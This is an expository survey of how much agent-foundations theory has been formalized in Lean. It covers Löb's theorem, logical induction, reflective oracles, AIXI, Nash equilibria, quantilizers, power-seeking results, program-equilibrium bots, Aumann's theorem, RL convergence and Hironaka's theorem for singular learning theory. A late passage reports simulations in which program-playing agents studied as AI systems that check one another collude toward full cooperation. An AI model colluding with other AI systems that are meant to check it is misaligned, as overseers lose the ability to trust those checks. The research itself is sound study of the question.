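Formalizing a single textbook costs between a few hundred dollars in subscriptions and $100,000 at metered rates, with later projects at the cheaper end. A small research group could afford that, but would find it harder to pay for people who can read the definitions, decide how general they should be, and keep the code working as Lean and Mathlib change. A group that only wants to know whether a theorem holds can skip much of this work and accept rough code or a few well-chosen axioms. The sphere-packing team's experience suggests planning for quality from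 the start if other researchers will extend the library.

All of these projects had a detailed human text to follow. How close the formalization of agent foundations can come to their speed therefore depends on how much of the theory it needs is already in textbooks rather than only in research papers and blog posts.

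## What agent foundations needs and what formal libraries contain

Textbooks cover most of the theory that agent foundations needs, and Lean already has a surprising amount of it. Eight results, some from the field and some that it borrows, illustrate well what is available and missing. They all have exact statements, so they are a poor guide to topics such as corrigibility, where the definitions are less settled.

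### Eight results and the objects they need

Löb's theorem applies to any formal theory T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If T proves the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ itself. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in T and wants to build a successor that does the same. The agent would like to prove in advance that whatever its successor proves is true, but by Löb's theorem it can do this only for statements it can already prove. Adding an axiom that T is sound gives a stronger theory that still can't prove its own soundness. Formalizing this in Lean requires representing formulas and proofs as objects, expressing "T proves φ" within T, and defining the agent and its successor.

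Logical induction deals with facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it hasn't had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm that gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities each day. No fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits by betting against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n. Formalizing this theorem requires formal sentences, a source of proofs, prices, traders and a definition of fast computation.

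Reflective oracles let programs reason about other programs that are reasoning about them. Such an oracle answers questions like "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M can toss coins and consult the same oracle. The theorem is that some oracle answers every such question correctly if it can answer at random in borderline cases, such as when the probability is exactly p. Changing the oracle's answers changes what the programs do, so the proof requires a fixed point, a set of answers that remains correct once the programs have used it. The proof also requires probabilistic programs with access to an oracle, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers maps that send a point to a set of points.

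Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by combining the predictions of all programs, giving each program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. If the sequence comes from any computable probability distribution, the expected total squared error is finite, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, applies a similar mixture to environments that respond to its actions, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Both need a universal machine and semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the total may be less than 1 because some programs never produce more output. AIXI also needs environments, policies and rewards.

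The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies describing an agent by a utility function. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries and its preferences are transitive. Suppose also that neither a small enough change in the probabilities nor mixing both lotteries with the same third one reverses a strict preference. Then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem requires only preferences and finite probability distributions.

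Nash's theorem states that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players may choose their strategies at random. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The usual proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a triangle, a tetrahedron or one of their higher-dimensional versions to itself leaves at least one point fixed.

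A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, is an agent that deliberately optimizes less hard. It starts from a distribution γ over actions that people consider fairly safe, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. Its probability Q(a) of choosing an action a is therefore at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, this gives

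Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

When q is one tenth, the expected cost is at most ten times that of following γ, even if c is unknown. The result requires a finite distribution, a ranking and a rule for an action that straddles the cut-off.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal behaviour tends to keep options open in Markov decision processes, where an agent moves between states and collects rewards. Roughly, suppose that the futures available after one action include a copy of all those available after a second. Then, for any reward function, among all the versions made by permuting its rewards across the states, at least as many favour the first action as the second. Formalizing this result requires decision processes, discounted rewards, optimal policies and permutations of states.

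### Logic and Löb's theorem

*Foundation* is a Lean library of mathematical logic whose main developers are Shogo Saitou and Mashu Noguchi. By October 2026 it contained Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and Löb's theorem.

Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ". The proof uses three facts. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T proves that □(φ → χ) and □φ together imply □χ. T also proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside T. The diagonal lemma also gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "□ψ → φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

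1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), so it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. T proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it proves □ψ → □φ and, by the assumption, □ψ → φ.
3. That last sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ, and hence φ.

The argument is short because it takes the three facts and the diagonal lemma as given. Proving them requires coding formulas and proofs as numbers, defining "x is a proof of φ" in arithmetic, and carrying out part of the reasoning inside arithmetic itself. An author can import all of this from Foundation.

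The library also covers provability logic, which treats □ as a symbol with its own rules, without reference to how arithmetic defines it. Löb's theorem becomes the formula □(□p → p) → □p. *Foundation* has arithmetical completeness theorems for several of these logics. In the best-known one, a formula follows from the rules exactly when every way of replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences gives a theorem of arithmetic. FairBot's behaviour depends only on what is provable, so an author can use a few lines of provability logic to work out what two FairBots do, then carry the answer over to arithmetic.

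The library's list of main results doesn't include the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Results about programs that actually run often need this version, because a real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Proving it requires tracking the length of every intermediate proof, which is harder than defining an agent and its successor.

### Computability

Mathlib defines the computable functions and proves that one of them can simulate all the others. It also proves that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and it includes a proof of Rice's theorem, which extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. That is enough for results about what agents can compute in principle, but logical induction also needs a theory of running time.

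CSLib is a library meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. It is meant to cover models of computation, algorithms and complexity, many of which had been formalized only in isolated projects or not at all (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026, *CSLib*). In February 2026 its core consisted of more general tools. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) describes reusable definitions for transition systems, which represent a computation as a series of steps between states. These accounts are already old, since Reservoir (2026) lists versions of CSLib up to 1 December.

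Barrett and colleagues also propose a simple way to count running time. A function returns its value together with a number of steps, and the person writing the function marks each operation that should count as a step. Their example is a program that sorts a list of length n, with a theorem that it makes at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons. They acknowledge that someone could misplace the marks, and that the method cannot directly show that no algorithm solves a problem faster than some limit.

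Those marks would not work for logical induction, because its criterion covers every polynomial-time trader. A function without marks counts as taking no time, however hard it is to compute. The polynomial-time traders would then include some that can decide which sentences T proves, and no computable market could prevent them from making unlimited profits. Formalizing logical induction therefore requires a machine model whose steps Lean can count.

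*Complexitylib*, a library that its developers write with AI assistance, defines multi-tape Turing machines, including probabilistic ones, and the standard complexity classes. It proves that one fixed machine can simulate every other with a polynomial slowdown. By October 2026 it also had a proof that its machines and CSLib's can simulate each other with at most a constant-factor slowdown, so results about polynomial time carry over between the two libraries.

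The formalization of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, has developed even faster. Milovanov (2026), in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity*, announced a Lean version of the basic theory on 23 February. Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) dates the library's latest release to 29 November. The README, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, now lists nearly all the numbered theorems of a 14-chapter textbook, as well as Solomonoff induction. The library has also corrected the literature on prediction, a subject close to agent foundations, with a counterexample to a lemma in the printed proof of some 2024 theorems.

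The README does not mention AIXI. An earlier project formalized Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4, another proof assistant, with universal agents in mind from the start. *On the formalisation of kolmogorov complexity* describes the theory as key to proving results about these agents, but its theorems are about complexity itself, such as the fact that no program can compute it.

### Probability

An agent chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far, its environment responds, and this can go on forever. To talk about expected reward, an author has to combine these steps into one probability distribution over infinite histories.

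Mathlib already contains the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which combines an infinite sequence of kernels into a distribution over whole trajectories. A kernel takes a history and returns a distribution over what comes next, so a formalization could model an agent interacting with its environment by alternating the agent's kernel with the environment's. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes how the theorem was formalized and uses it to construct products of arbitrary families of probability distributions, which cover infinitely many independent coin tosses.

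The theorem does not apply directly to AIXI, because it requires full probability distributions and AIXI uses semimeasures. One solution is to add an outcome meaning "the program produced nothing more" and give it the missing probability. This changes the definition slightly but should not require new theory.

Mathlib also has conditional expectation, which averages a quantity given partial information, and martingales, which model a gambler's wealth in a fair game. It contains the theorem that suitably bounded martingales converge, which many proofs about learning and prediction use.

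A library's index may name a theorem that the library doesn't fully prove. The README of *formal-mathfin*, a library of mathematical finance that also contains a good deal of other probability theory, is unusually open about this. It lists 804 results and describes 20 as reduced versions. Eleven of the 20 assume a structure that already includes the textbook conclusion. Lean accepts the code because the assumptions are explicit. Five of those eleven are theorems on Markov chains, which are Markov decision processes without actions.

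### Games and fixed points

Mathlib had no game theory in spring 2026, according to LeanEval's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, part of a public list of problems for AI provers. LeanEval's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* reports that Mathlib also lacked Brouwer's theorem, although Lean versions existed elsewhere.

*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) builds everything from finite counting up to Nash's theorem in 4,768 lines. Mathlib supplied finite sets, continuity, compactness and the standard simplex, the set of lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Such a list can represent a player's probabilities of choosing each of n strategies.

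To find a fixed point of a continuous map f on the simplex, Lyu and Li place a grid on it and label each grid point x with a coordinate that f does not decrease. Such a coordinate exists because the coordinates of x and of f(x) both sum to 1. Scarf's theorem, a result about labelled finite sets, then gives a cluster of grid points whose labels match the coordinates associated with the cluster. Its proof resembles a walk through a house. For a given label, one suitable door leads in from outside, every inner door joins two rooms, and every room of the wrong kind has exactly two suitable doors. The walk can therefore end only in a room of the right kind, which is the cluster.

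As the grid gets finer, the clusters shrink and some sequence of them converges to a point z. In every coordinate that appears as a label, f(z) is at least as large as z, and all the other coordinates of z are zero. Since the coordinates of z and the coordinates of f(z) each add up to 1, f(z) must equal z.

A game with several players needs a product of simplices, one for each player. Lyu and Li place the product inside a single larger simplex and construct a continuous map back, so that Brouwer's theorem for the larger simplex gives a fixed point in the product. Nash's theorem follows by applying this to a map that shifts each player towards more profitable strategies. *Game Theory Formalization in Lean*, the library's README, shows how another author can use the result:

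```
example (G : FinGame) : ∃ σ : G.mixedS, G.mixedNashEquilibrium σ :=
  ExistsNashEq G
```

Every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The library depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A broader library, *EconCSLib* (2026), had over 40,000 lines by June. It covers several kinds of games and auctions, as well as Brouwer's theorem and the minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, showing that the utility function exists and is unique. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) had already proved the same result in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

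Formalizations are easy to overlook. According to the notes to LeanEval's Nash problem, a search found no proof of the theorem in any major proof assistant. Yet Kim Morrison, who submitted the problem, had opened a chat thread titled *Nash equilibrium in finite games (Using Brouwer fixed point)* about a Lean proof in September 2025. Isabelle has also had a proof, described in *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), since at least May 2026.

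### The inventory

The table describes Mathlib as of spring 2026, EconCSLib as of June, Foundation and Complexitylib as of October, and the Kolmogorov library as of 29 November. "Not found" means only that the object isn't in the documented contents of these libraries. The table leaves out small projects on agent theory itself, such as those on program games and Aumann's agreement theorem, except where it mentions reinforcement learning.

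| Object | Needed for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Formal arithmetic, provability, Löb's theorem | self-trusting agents, logical induction | another Lean library: *Foundation* |
| Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length | programs that must stop searching | not found |
| Computable functions, halting problem | most results about programs | Mathlib |
| Polynomial time, complexity classes | logical induction | another Lean library: *Complexitylib* |
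| Random programs with a randomized oracle | reflective oracles | not found |
| Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction | universal prediction, AIXI | another Lean library: *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* |
| Kernels, infinite histories and products | AIXI, other agents that act repeatedly | Mathlib |
| Conditional expectation, martingales | learning and prediction | Mathlib |
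| AIXI and its environments | AIXI | not found |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | utility functions | another Lean library: Li |
| Brouwer's theorem | Nash equilibria, logical induction | other Lean libraries: Lyu and Li, *EconCSLib* |
| Kakutani's theorem | reflective oracles | not found |
| Finite games, Nash equilibria | game theory | another Lean library: Lyu and Li |
| Finite distributions | quantilizers | Mathlib |
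| Quantilizers | quantilizers | not found |
| Markov decision processes | power-seeking | small Lean projects on reinforcement learning |
| Turner's comparison of reward functions | power-seeking | not found |
| Markets, traders, exploitation | logical induction | not found |

Every one of these objects found in another proof assistant was also found in Lean. HOL4 and Isabelle were ahead of Lean on Kolmogorov complexity and expected utility, but Lean now has both.

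### Logical induction, piece by piece

Logical induction is a good test because its proof draws on logic, complexity theory and topology. It treats probabilities as prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents.

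The definitions build on one another:

- A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before. The set for day n could hold every theorem that a proof search has found by then.
- A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in that day's set true and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
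- A *market* is a computable sequence of prices, one list for each day, with every price a fraction between 0 and 1.
- A *trader* produces a trading rule each day. The rule turns the prices so far, including today's, into the number of shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences. It may use addition, multiplication, maximums and a safe form of division, so small price changes lead to small changes in the trade. The trader counts as efficient if a machine can write down the rule for day n in time polynomial in n.
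- A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

Suppose that shares of φ and "not φ" always cost 45 cents each. A trader can buy 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.1 shares of both every day. This costs 9 cents, and the shares are worth 10 cents in every plausible world, so the trader gains a cent a day and exploits the market. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it.

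Exploitation takes only a few lines of Lean once the other objects exist:

```
def Exploits {World : Type} (worth : ℕ → World → ℝ)
    (plausible : ℕ → Set World) : Prop :=
  BddBelow {x : ℝ | ∃ n, ∃ W ∈ plausible n, x = worth n W} ∧
  ¬ BddAbove {x : ℝ | ∃ n, ∃ W ∈ plausible n, x = worth n W}
```

Here `worth n W` is the value of the trader's holdings after day n if W is the true world. Mathlib defines `BddBelow` and `BddAbove`, which mean that a set of numbers has a lower bound or an upper bound, respectively, and `¬` means "not".

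The main theorem is that a computable market meeting the criterion exists for every deductive process. The construction starts with a single trading rule and finds prices at which that rule can't profit. Let T(φ) be the number of shares of φ the rule would buy at today's prices, with a negative number for a sale. Adding T(φ) to the price of each sentence φ the rule trades, while keeping the result between 0 and 1, gives a continuous map from lists of prices to lists of prices. By Brouwer's theorem, this map has a fixed point. At the fixed point, the rule buys a share only if its price is $1 and sells one only if its price is $0, and neither trade can make money in any world.

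Trading rules must be continuous, because a discontinuous rule may have no fixed point. For example, a rule that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more has none. A rule that buys 0.8 − p shares at a price of p dollars is continuous and has a fixed point at 80 cents, where it stops trading.

The prices at a fixed point might not be fractions, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the rule's profit on day n to 2⁻ⁿ. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search ends. The rule's total profit over all days is then at most 1.

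The remaining step combines all efficient traders into one. For every pair of positive integers k and b, the algorithm scales down the trades of trader number k so that it can never lose more than a budget b, then multiplies the result by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The combined trader makes the sum of all these trades and can lose at most 2 in total. If some trader exploited the market, its losses would have a limit, so a large enough budget would never restrict it. Its profits would still have no upper limit after being multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and the other trades in the sum could not cancel them because their losses are limited. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the combined trader earns at most 1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

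| Part | What exists | What someone must write |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, proofs and plausible worlds | first-order logic in *Foundation* | truth assignments that treat quantified sentences as indivisible |
| Deductive process, market, exploitation | sets, sequences and limits in Mathlib | short definitions |
| Trading rules | continuity of sums, products and maximums in Mathlib | a small language for rules, and a proof that every rule is continuous |
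| Efficient traders | polynomial time and a universal machine in *Complexitylib* | a way to write rules as machine output, and a list of all efficient traders |
| Fixed point | Brouwer's theorem for products of simplices in Lyu and Li | its application to lists of prices |
| Budgets and the combined trader | finite and infinite sums in Mathlib | the definitions and the bounds on losses |
| Computability of the whole market | basic computable functions in Mathlib | a proof for every part of the algorithm |

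The fixed-point step fits the existing library especially well. A price p corresponds to the point (p, 1 − p) in a simplex with two coordinates, so a list of k prices corresponds to a point in a product of k such simplices. Lyu and Li's version of Brouwer's theorem covers every finite product of simplices.

The last row of the table is probably the most tedious to formalize. Lean lets an author define a function without giving a way to compute it, so someone would have to prove separately that each part of the algorithm is computable, including the arithmetic on fractions. This requires no new mathematics, but published proofs usually assume computability without proving it.

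The construction takes up only about nine pages of Garrabrant and colleagues' paper. More than 50 further pages contain proofs of what follows from the criterion, for instance that a logical inductor's probabilities become consistent in the limit and that it learns to trust its future beliefs. Most of these proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market without the property being proved. Formalizing them would add a lot of code but few new prerequisites. One of them compares the market with Solomonoff's predictor, which the Kolmogorov library already has.

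### How deep the gaps are

Most of the missing pieces are modest definitions and proofs built on standard theory. The quantilizer's cost bound needs a definition and a short inequality. Turner's theorem takes more work, but it mainly uses finite sets, permutations and linear algebra, which Mathlib covers well. The existence theorem for logical induction might take several thousand lines, roughly as many as Lyu and Li wrote, but this is a guess, and the proofs of computability could add more.

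Arithmetic geometry takes far more code. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is over 2,700 times as long as the Nash development, and it would still be much longer if every duplicate were removed. The draft statement of the Hodge conjecture alone took more than twice as many lines as Lyu and Li needed to state and prove Scarf's, Brouwer's and Nash's theorems.

Reflective oracles have the largest gap among the eight results, because the libraries lack both the oracle programs and Kakutani's theorem, the fixed-point theorem usually used. An author could probably avoid Kakutani's theorem by limiting the programs to a fixed number of steps and replacing the oracle's sudden changes of answer with gradual ones. Brouwer's theorem would then handle finitely many questions, and compactness would supply an oracle for all of them. The version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length has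 no such obvious shortcut, because it has to track proof length, which the ordinary proof ignores.

Provers can already fill moderate gaps in formal libraries. Four of them solved LeanEval's Nash problem between 25 May and 2 June 2026, starting with ByteDance's Seed Prover. The problem supplied definitions of a game and an equilibrium, but Mathlib had neither game theory nor Brouwer's theorem, so the provers presumably had to prove some fixed-point theorem themselves.

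Connecting the libraries may be harder than filling the gaps. The Kolmogorov library represents programs as partial functions, Complexitylib uses Turing machines, and Foundation has its own formal arithmetic. The Kolmogorov library also proves its incompleteness results for an abstract formal system instead of a concrete theory of arithmetic. A formalization of logical induction would have to combine several of these approaches. The libraries also use different versions of Lean, so someone would have to update them to a common version and fix whatever broke. They would also have to choose a standard definition of "program", and every later theorem about agents that read each other's code would depend on that choice.

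## Formalizations of agent theory and alignment theory so far

In 2026, a team based mainly at ETH Zürich proved in Lean the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, for a project on programs that read each other's source code. The general libraries don't appear to contain this version of the theorem. Other teams have formalized Aumann's agreement theorem, some theory of reinforcement learning, and a geometry theorem that a safety startup wanted for its research.

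### Programs that read each other's source code

In open-source game theory, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it cooperates or defects. Several of the standard programs come from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a paper by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell that also lists open problems.

The Zürich team's first version covered nine programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes how the team wrote Lean proofs by hand for the outcomes of all 45 pairings, including each program's match against itself. An AI pipeline built on this library then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help.

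A later version has 12 programs and about 159,000 lines of Lean. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, report that it took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and AI agents running on Claude models wrote most of the code.

The main program is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a FairBot with a limit on proof length. DupocBot(k) looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise.

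Two copies of DupocBot(k) seem unable to cooperate, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. Let φ[k] be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", and let □ₖφ[k] mean that φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols in S, the formal system the programs use.

1. If φ[k] has such a proof, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]. This follows from the program's code, and S can prove it for every k at once.
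2. The bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to exactly this situation. If S proves □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for all large k, then φ[k] itself has a proof of at most k symbols once k is large enough.
3. Both copies therefore find a proof, and both cooperate.

The second step is much harder to formalize than the others. In the ordinary proof, it turns a proof of φ into a proof that φ is provable, and the bounded version also needs a limit on the length of the second proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell assumed that this length grows in proportion to the length of the first proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that S can prove it too. The weaker limit is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is eventually far smaller than k.

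The theorem doesn't give the value of k at which cooperation starts, and that value may be enormous. Even (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k for nearly all k up to about 2¹⁰⁸, so this argument probably guarantees cooperation only for searches that no real computer could finish.

This supporting result took 96,000 lines, about 20 times as many as Lyu and Li's whole development of Nash's theorem. *Foundation* already had formal arithmetic and a way to express "d is a proof of x" in it, but the team had to add a measure of proof length and everything that depends on it. The gap was therefore large, but the project's records show only five days of work on it. The outcomes of the matches took 20,000 lines and eight days.

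### How the definitions affected the results

The match between DupocBot and CupodBot settled an open problem from 2022. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so it is DupocBot with the two actions swapped. In S, swapping the actions in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. If DupocBot cooperated, it would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would in fact defect. This is impossible because S proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

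This argument works because of how the team designed S. Every symbol adds one to a proof's length, and S includes the axiom about the two actions in both orders. S also names programs so that swapping the actions in a program's name gives the name of the swapped program. An ordinary code number would not change under the swap, and the argument would fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell had not fixed a system, and Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for S. Another reasonable choice of definitions might have left the problem open.

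The team also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which said that a program called DIMCID would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it can prove the implication "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Any proof that DIMCID defects also proves this implication, since an implication with a false condition is true. A short enough proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect. The bounded Löb theorem shows that such a proof exists for large k, so DIMCID defects against every opponent. This argument is short enough that a careful reader could have found the mistake without Lean.

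The team determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairs. The other nine depend on an open question about proof length. For example, CupodTrollBot looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if the search fails, so it cooperates with every program except CupodBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that this search fails. S can prove that the search fails, but nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists, so the Lean code gives the outcome for each case.

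Part of *Formalized Agent Foundations*, a Lean library by A. M. Berns, covers agents that can use proofs of any length, according to Duclaux and colleagues. That part therefore avoids the most laborious step, which is tracking proof length. An author needs the 96,000 lines only if FairBot is defined with a limit on proof length.

The researchers used these outcomes to study collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. They simulated 1,000 populations of eight of the programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairs depend on the open question, and when the team assumed the opposite answer, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. In further experiments where the programs had only partial information about their opponents, full cooperation appeared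 once that information passed a threshold, which was higher for more cautious programs.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose the first gives an event E a probability of p, the second gives it q, and both numbers are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Then p must equal q, as *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states the theorem.

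The proof divides the possible states of the world into cells for each person, where a cell contains the states that the person can't tell apart. Let M be the smallest set that contains the true state and consists of whole cells for both people. Common knowledge means that the first person's probability for E is p in each of their cells inside M, so P(E ∩ C) = p · P(C) for each such cell C. Summing over these cells gives P(E ∩ M) = p · P(M). The same sum over the second person's cells gives P(E ∩ M) = q · P(M), so p = q.

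The proof assumes that both people use the same starting distribution P, that their information divides the states into cells, and that P(M) is greater than zero. Without a shared starting distribution, they can disagree with full knowledge of each other's views, as when one starts with a probability of 30% for rain, the other starts with 70%, and neither learns anything. A paper proof can leave some of these conditions unstated, but a Lean proof has to make every condition it uses explicit.

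Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains the Lean files for a paper on "assumption accounting". The company gave AxiomProver two theorems, Aumann's and a version for p-belief, which replaces knowledge with belief of at least a given probability. The published files include the prover's inputs and outputs. People cleaned up the proof of Aumann's theorem, but the proof of the p-belief version was left as the prover produced it.

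The project's README doesn't give the time or cost, or mention any part that was hard. The finite form of the theorem needs little more than sums over sets, so a missing library probably wasn't much of an obstacle. The files include a warning that they may not work with versions of Lean other than 4.28.0.

### Reinforcement learning

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved that two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear TD, converge. Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. When the agent receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′, the algorithm moves the estimate a little towards r + γ maxᵦ q(s′, b), where γ discounts later rewards and b ranges over the available actions. Zhang proved that, under suitable conditions, these estimates converge to the correct values with probability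 1. Linear TD estimates the reward an agent can expect from a fixed way of behaving.

These results were already known, but convergence proofs in reinforcement learning are full of details that authors get wrong, so Zhang had reason to check them. One 2012 paper has an erratum for a major result that was entirely wrong, and the first edition of a standard textbook had a major gap.

Mathlib already had the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem for distributions over infinite histories. It did not have convenient tools for the usual proof, which compares the algorithm with a differential equation. Zhang therefore chose a different proof based on the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Let Vₙ ≥ 0 measure the error after n steps, and suppose that

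E[Vₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 + aₙ)Vₙ − bₙ + cₙ,

where aₙ, bₙ and cₙ are never negative and the sums of all the aₙ and of all the cₙ are finite. The theorem states that, with probability 1, Vₙ converges and the sum of the bₙ is finite. In a typical application, bₙ is a constant times αₙVₙ, where αₙ is the size of the algorithm's nth step and the step sizes have an infinite sum. If Vₙ converged to anything above zero, the bₙ would add up to infinity, so the error must go to zero.

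The theorem doesn't apply directly, because each state in a run depends on the one before, and the random errors need not average to zero given the past. Zhang dealt with this by following the algorithm only at selected steps, a recent technique that makes the errors easier to control. Much of the supporting theory was also missing. The library's README, *RL Theory in Lean*, lists basic results on Markov chains, transition probability matrices and long-run distributions, as well as the Robbins–Siegmund theorem.

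The project took three months of part-time work by someone who had never used Lean. Language models explained Lean, found lemmas in Mathlib and proved some small ones. Zhang thought that, as of November 2025, the models could not have done the project alone. They were mostly good at proving statements that somebody had already formalized, and could not yet translate statements reliably or design a framework that others could extend.

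Provers have improved a great deal since then. In a later post, gasstationmanager, who is not an expert in the theory, described using the coding tools Codex and Claude Code to formalize the convergence of another learning algorithm, stochastic gradient descent. That work includes a separate proof of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Zhang's point about statements and frameworks has held up better. The Zürich team still designed its own statements and framework in 2026, although ProofLoom's repairs suggest that AI can now do part of that work.

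In 2024, Chevallier formalized Dvoretzky's theorem, another convergence result, in Isabelle. That earlier project stopped short of Q-learning, though Chevallier thought a proof was very close. Zhang disagrees, because the proof would still have to show that the algorithm updates the estimate for every state and action often enough, and Chevallier's work had no formal probability distribution over whole histories with which to express this. Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem gave Zhang that distribution, so the library made an important difference in this case.

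### Resolution of singularities

In 2026, the AI safety startup Resolution formalized Heisuke Hironaka's theorem that singularities can always be resolved over number systems such as the real and complex numbers. A singularity is a point where a geometric object isn't smooth, such as where a curve crosses itself. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Resolution of singularities* defines resolving singularities as replacing the object with a smooth one that is the same almost everywhere. For the crossing curve, this can be done by pulling the two strands apart.

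The company wanted the theorem for singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can give the same behavior. For example, suppose a model with two weights, x and y, multiplies its input by xy, and the correct output is always 0. Its loss is proportional to (xy)², which is zero along both axes, including the origin, where they cross. Classical statistics relies on the loss being bowl-shaped around a single best setting, as x² + y² is.

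The difference affects how many settings are nearly perfect. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of settings have (xy)² below 0.0001, compared with 0.008% for x² + y². As the threshold ε shrinks, this share falls roughly like ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 for (xy)² and 1 for x² + y². Under standard conditions, the average error of Bayesian prediction after n examples is about λ/n, so a smaller λ means better generalization.

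The loss (xy)² is a product of powers, so its λ is easy to find. Most loss functions aren't, but Hironaka's theorem provides a change of coordinates that turns any suitably smooth loss into such a product near each point, apart from a factor that doesn't affect λ. One can then calculate λ from the powers. The theory's general results rely on this step. Safety researchers are interested in λ because it may help them tell how a network has learned to generalize. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project, suggests that related techniques should work even on industry-scale networks.

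*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) quotes the company's account of the work. A researcher and AI agents first wrote two plans, a short one for people and a 112-page one that followed the existing literature in small steps. One agent then directed others that worked out the mathematics, wrote Lean and checked that the project stayed on track. The work took about a week, produced about 600,000 lines and used tokens costing an estimated $135,000.

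The company says it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory and can now automate more of that theory, for example to understand sampling better. It hopes to use this understanding to shape how models learn. The passages Clark quotes don't name a new theorem, so it is hard to tell how much the formalization has helped.

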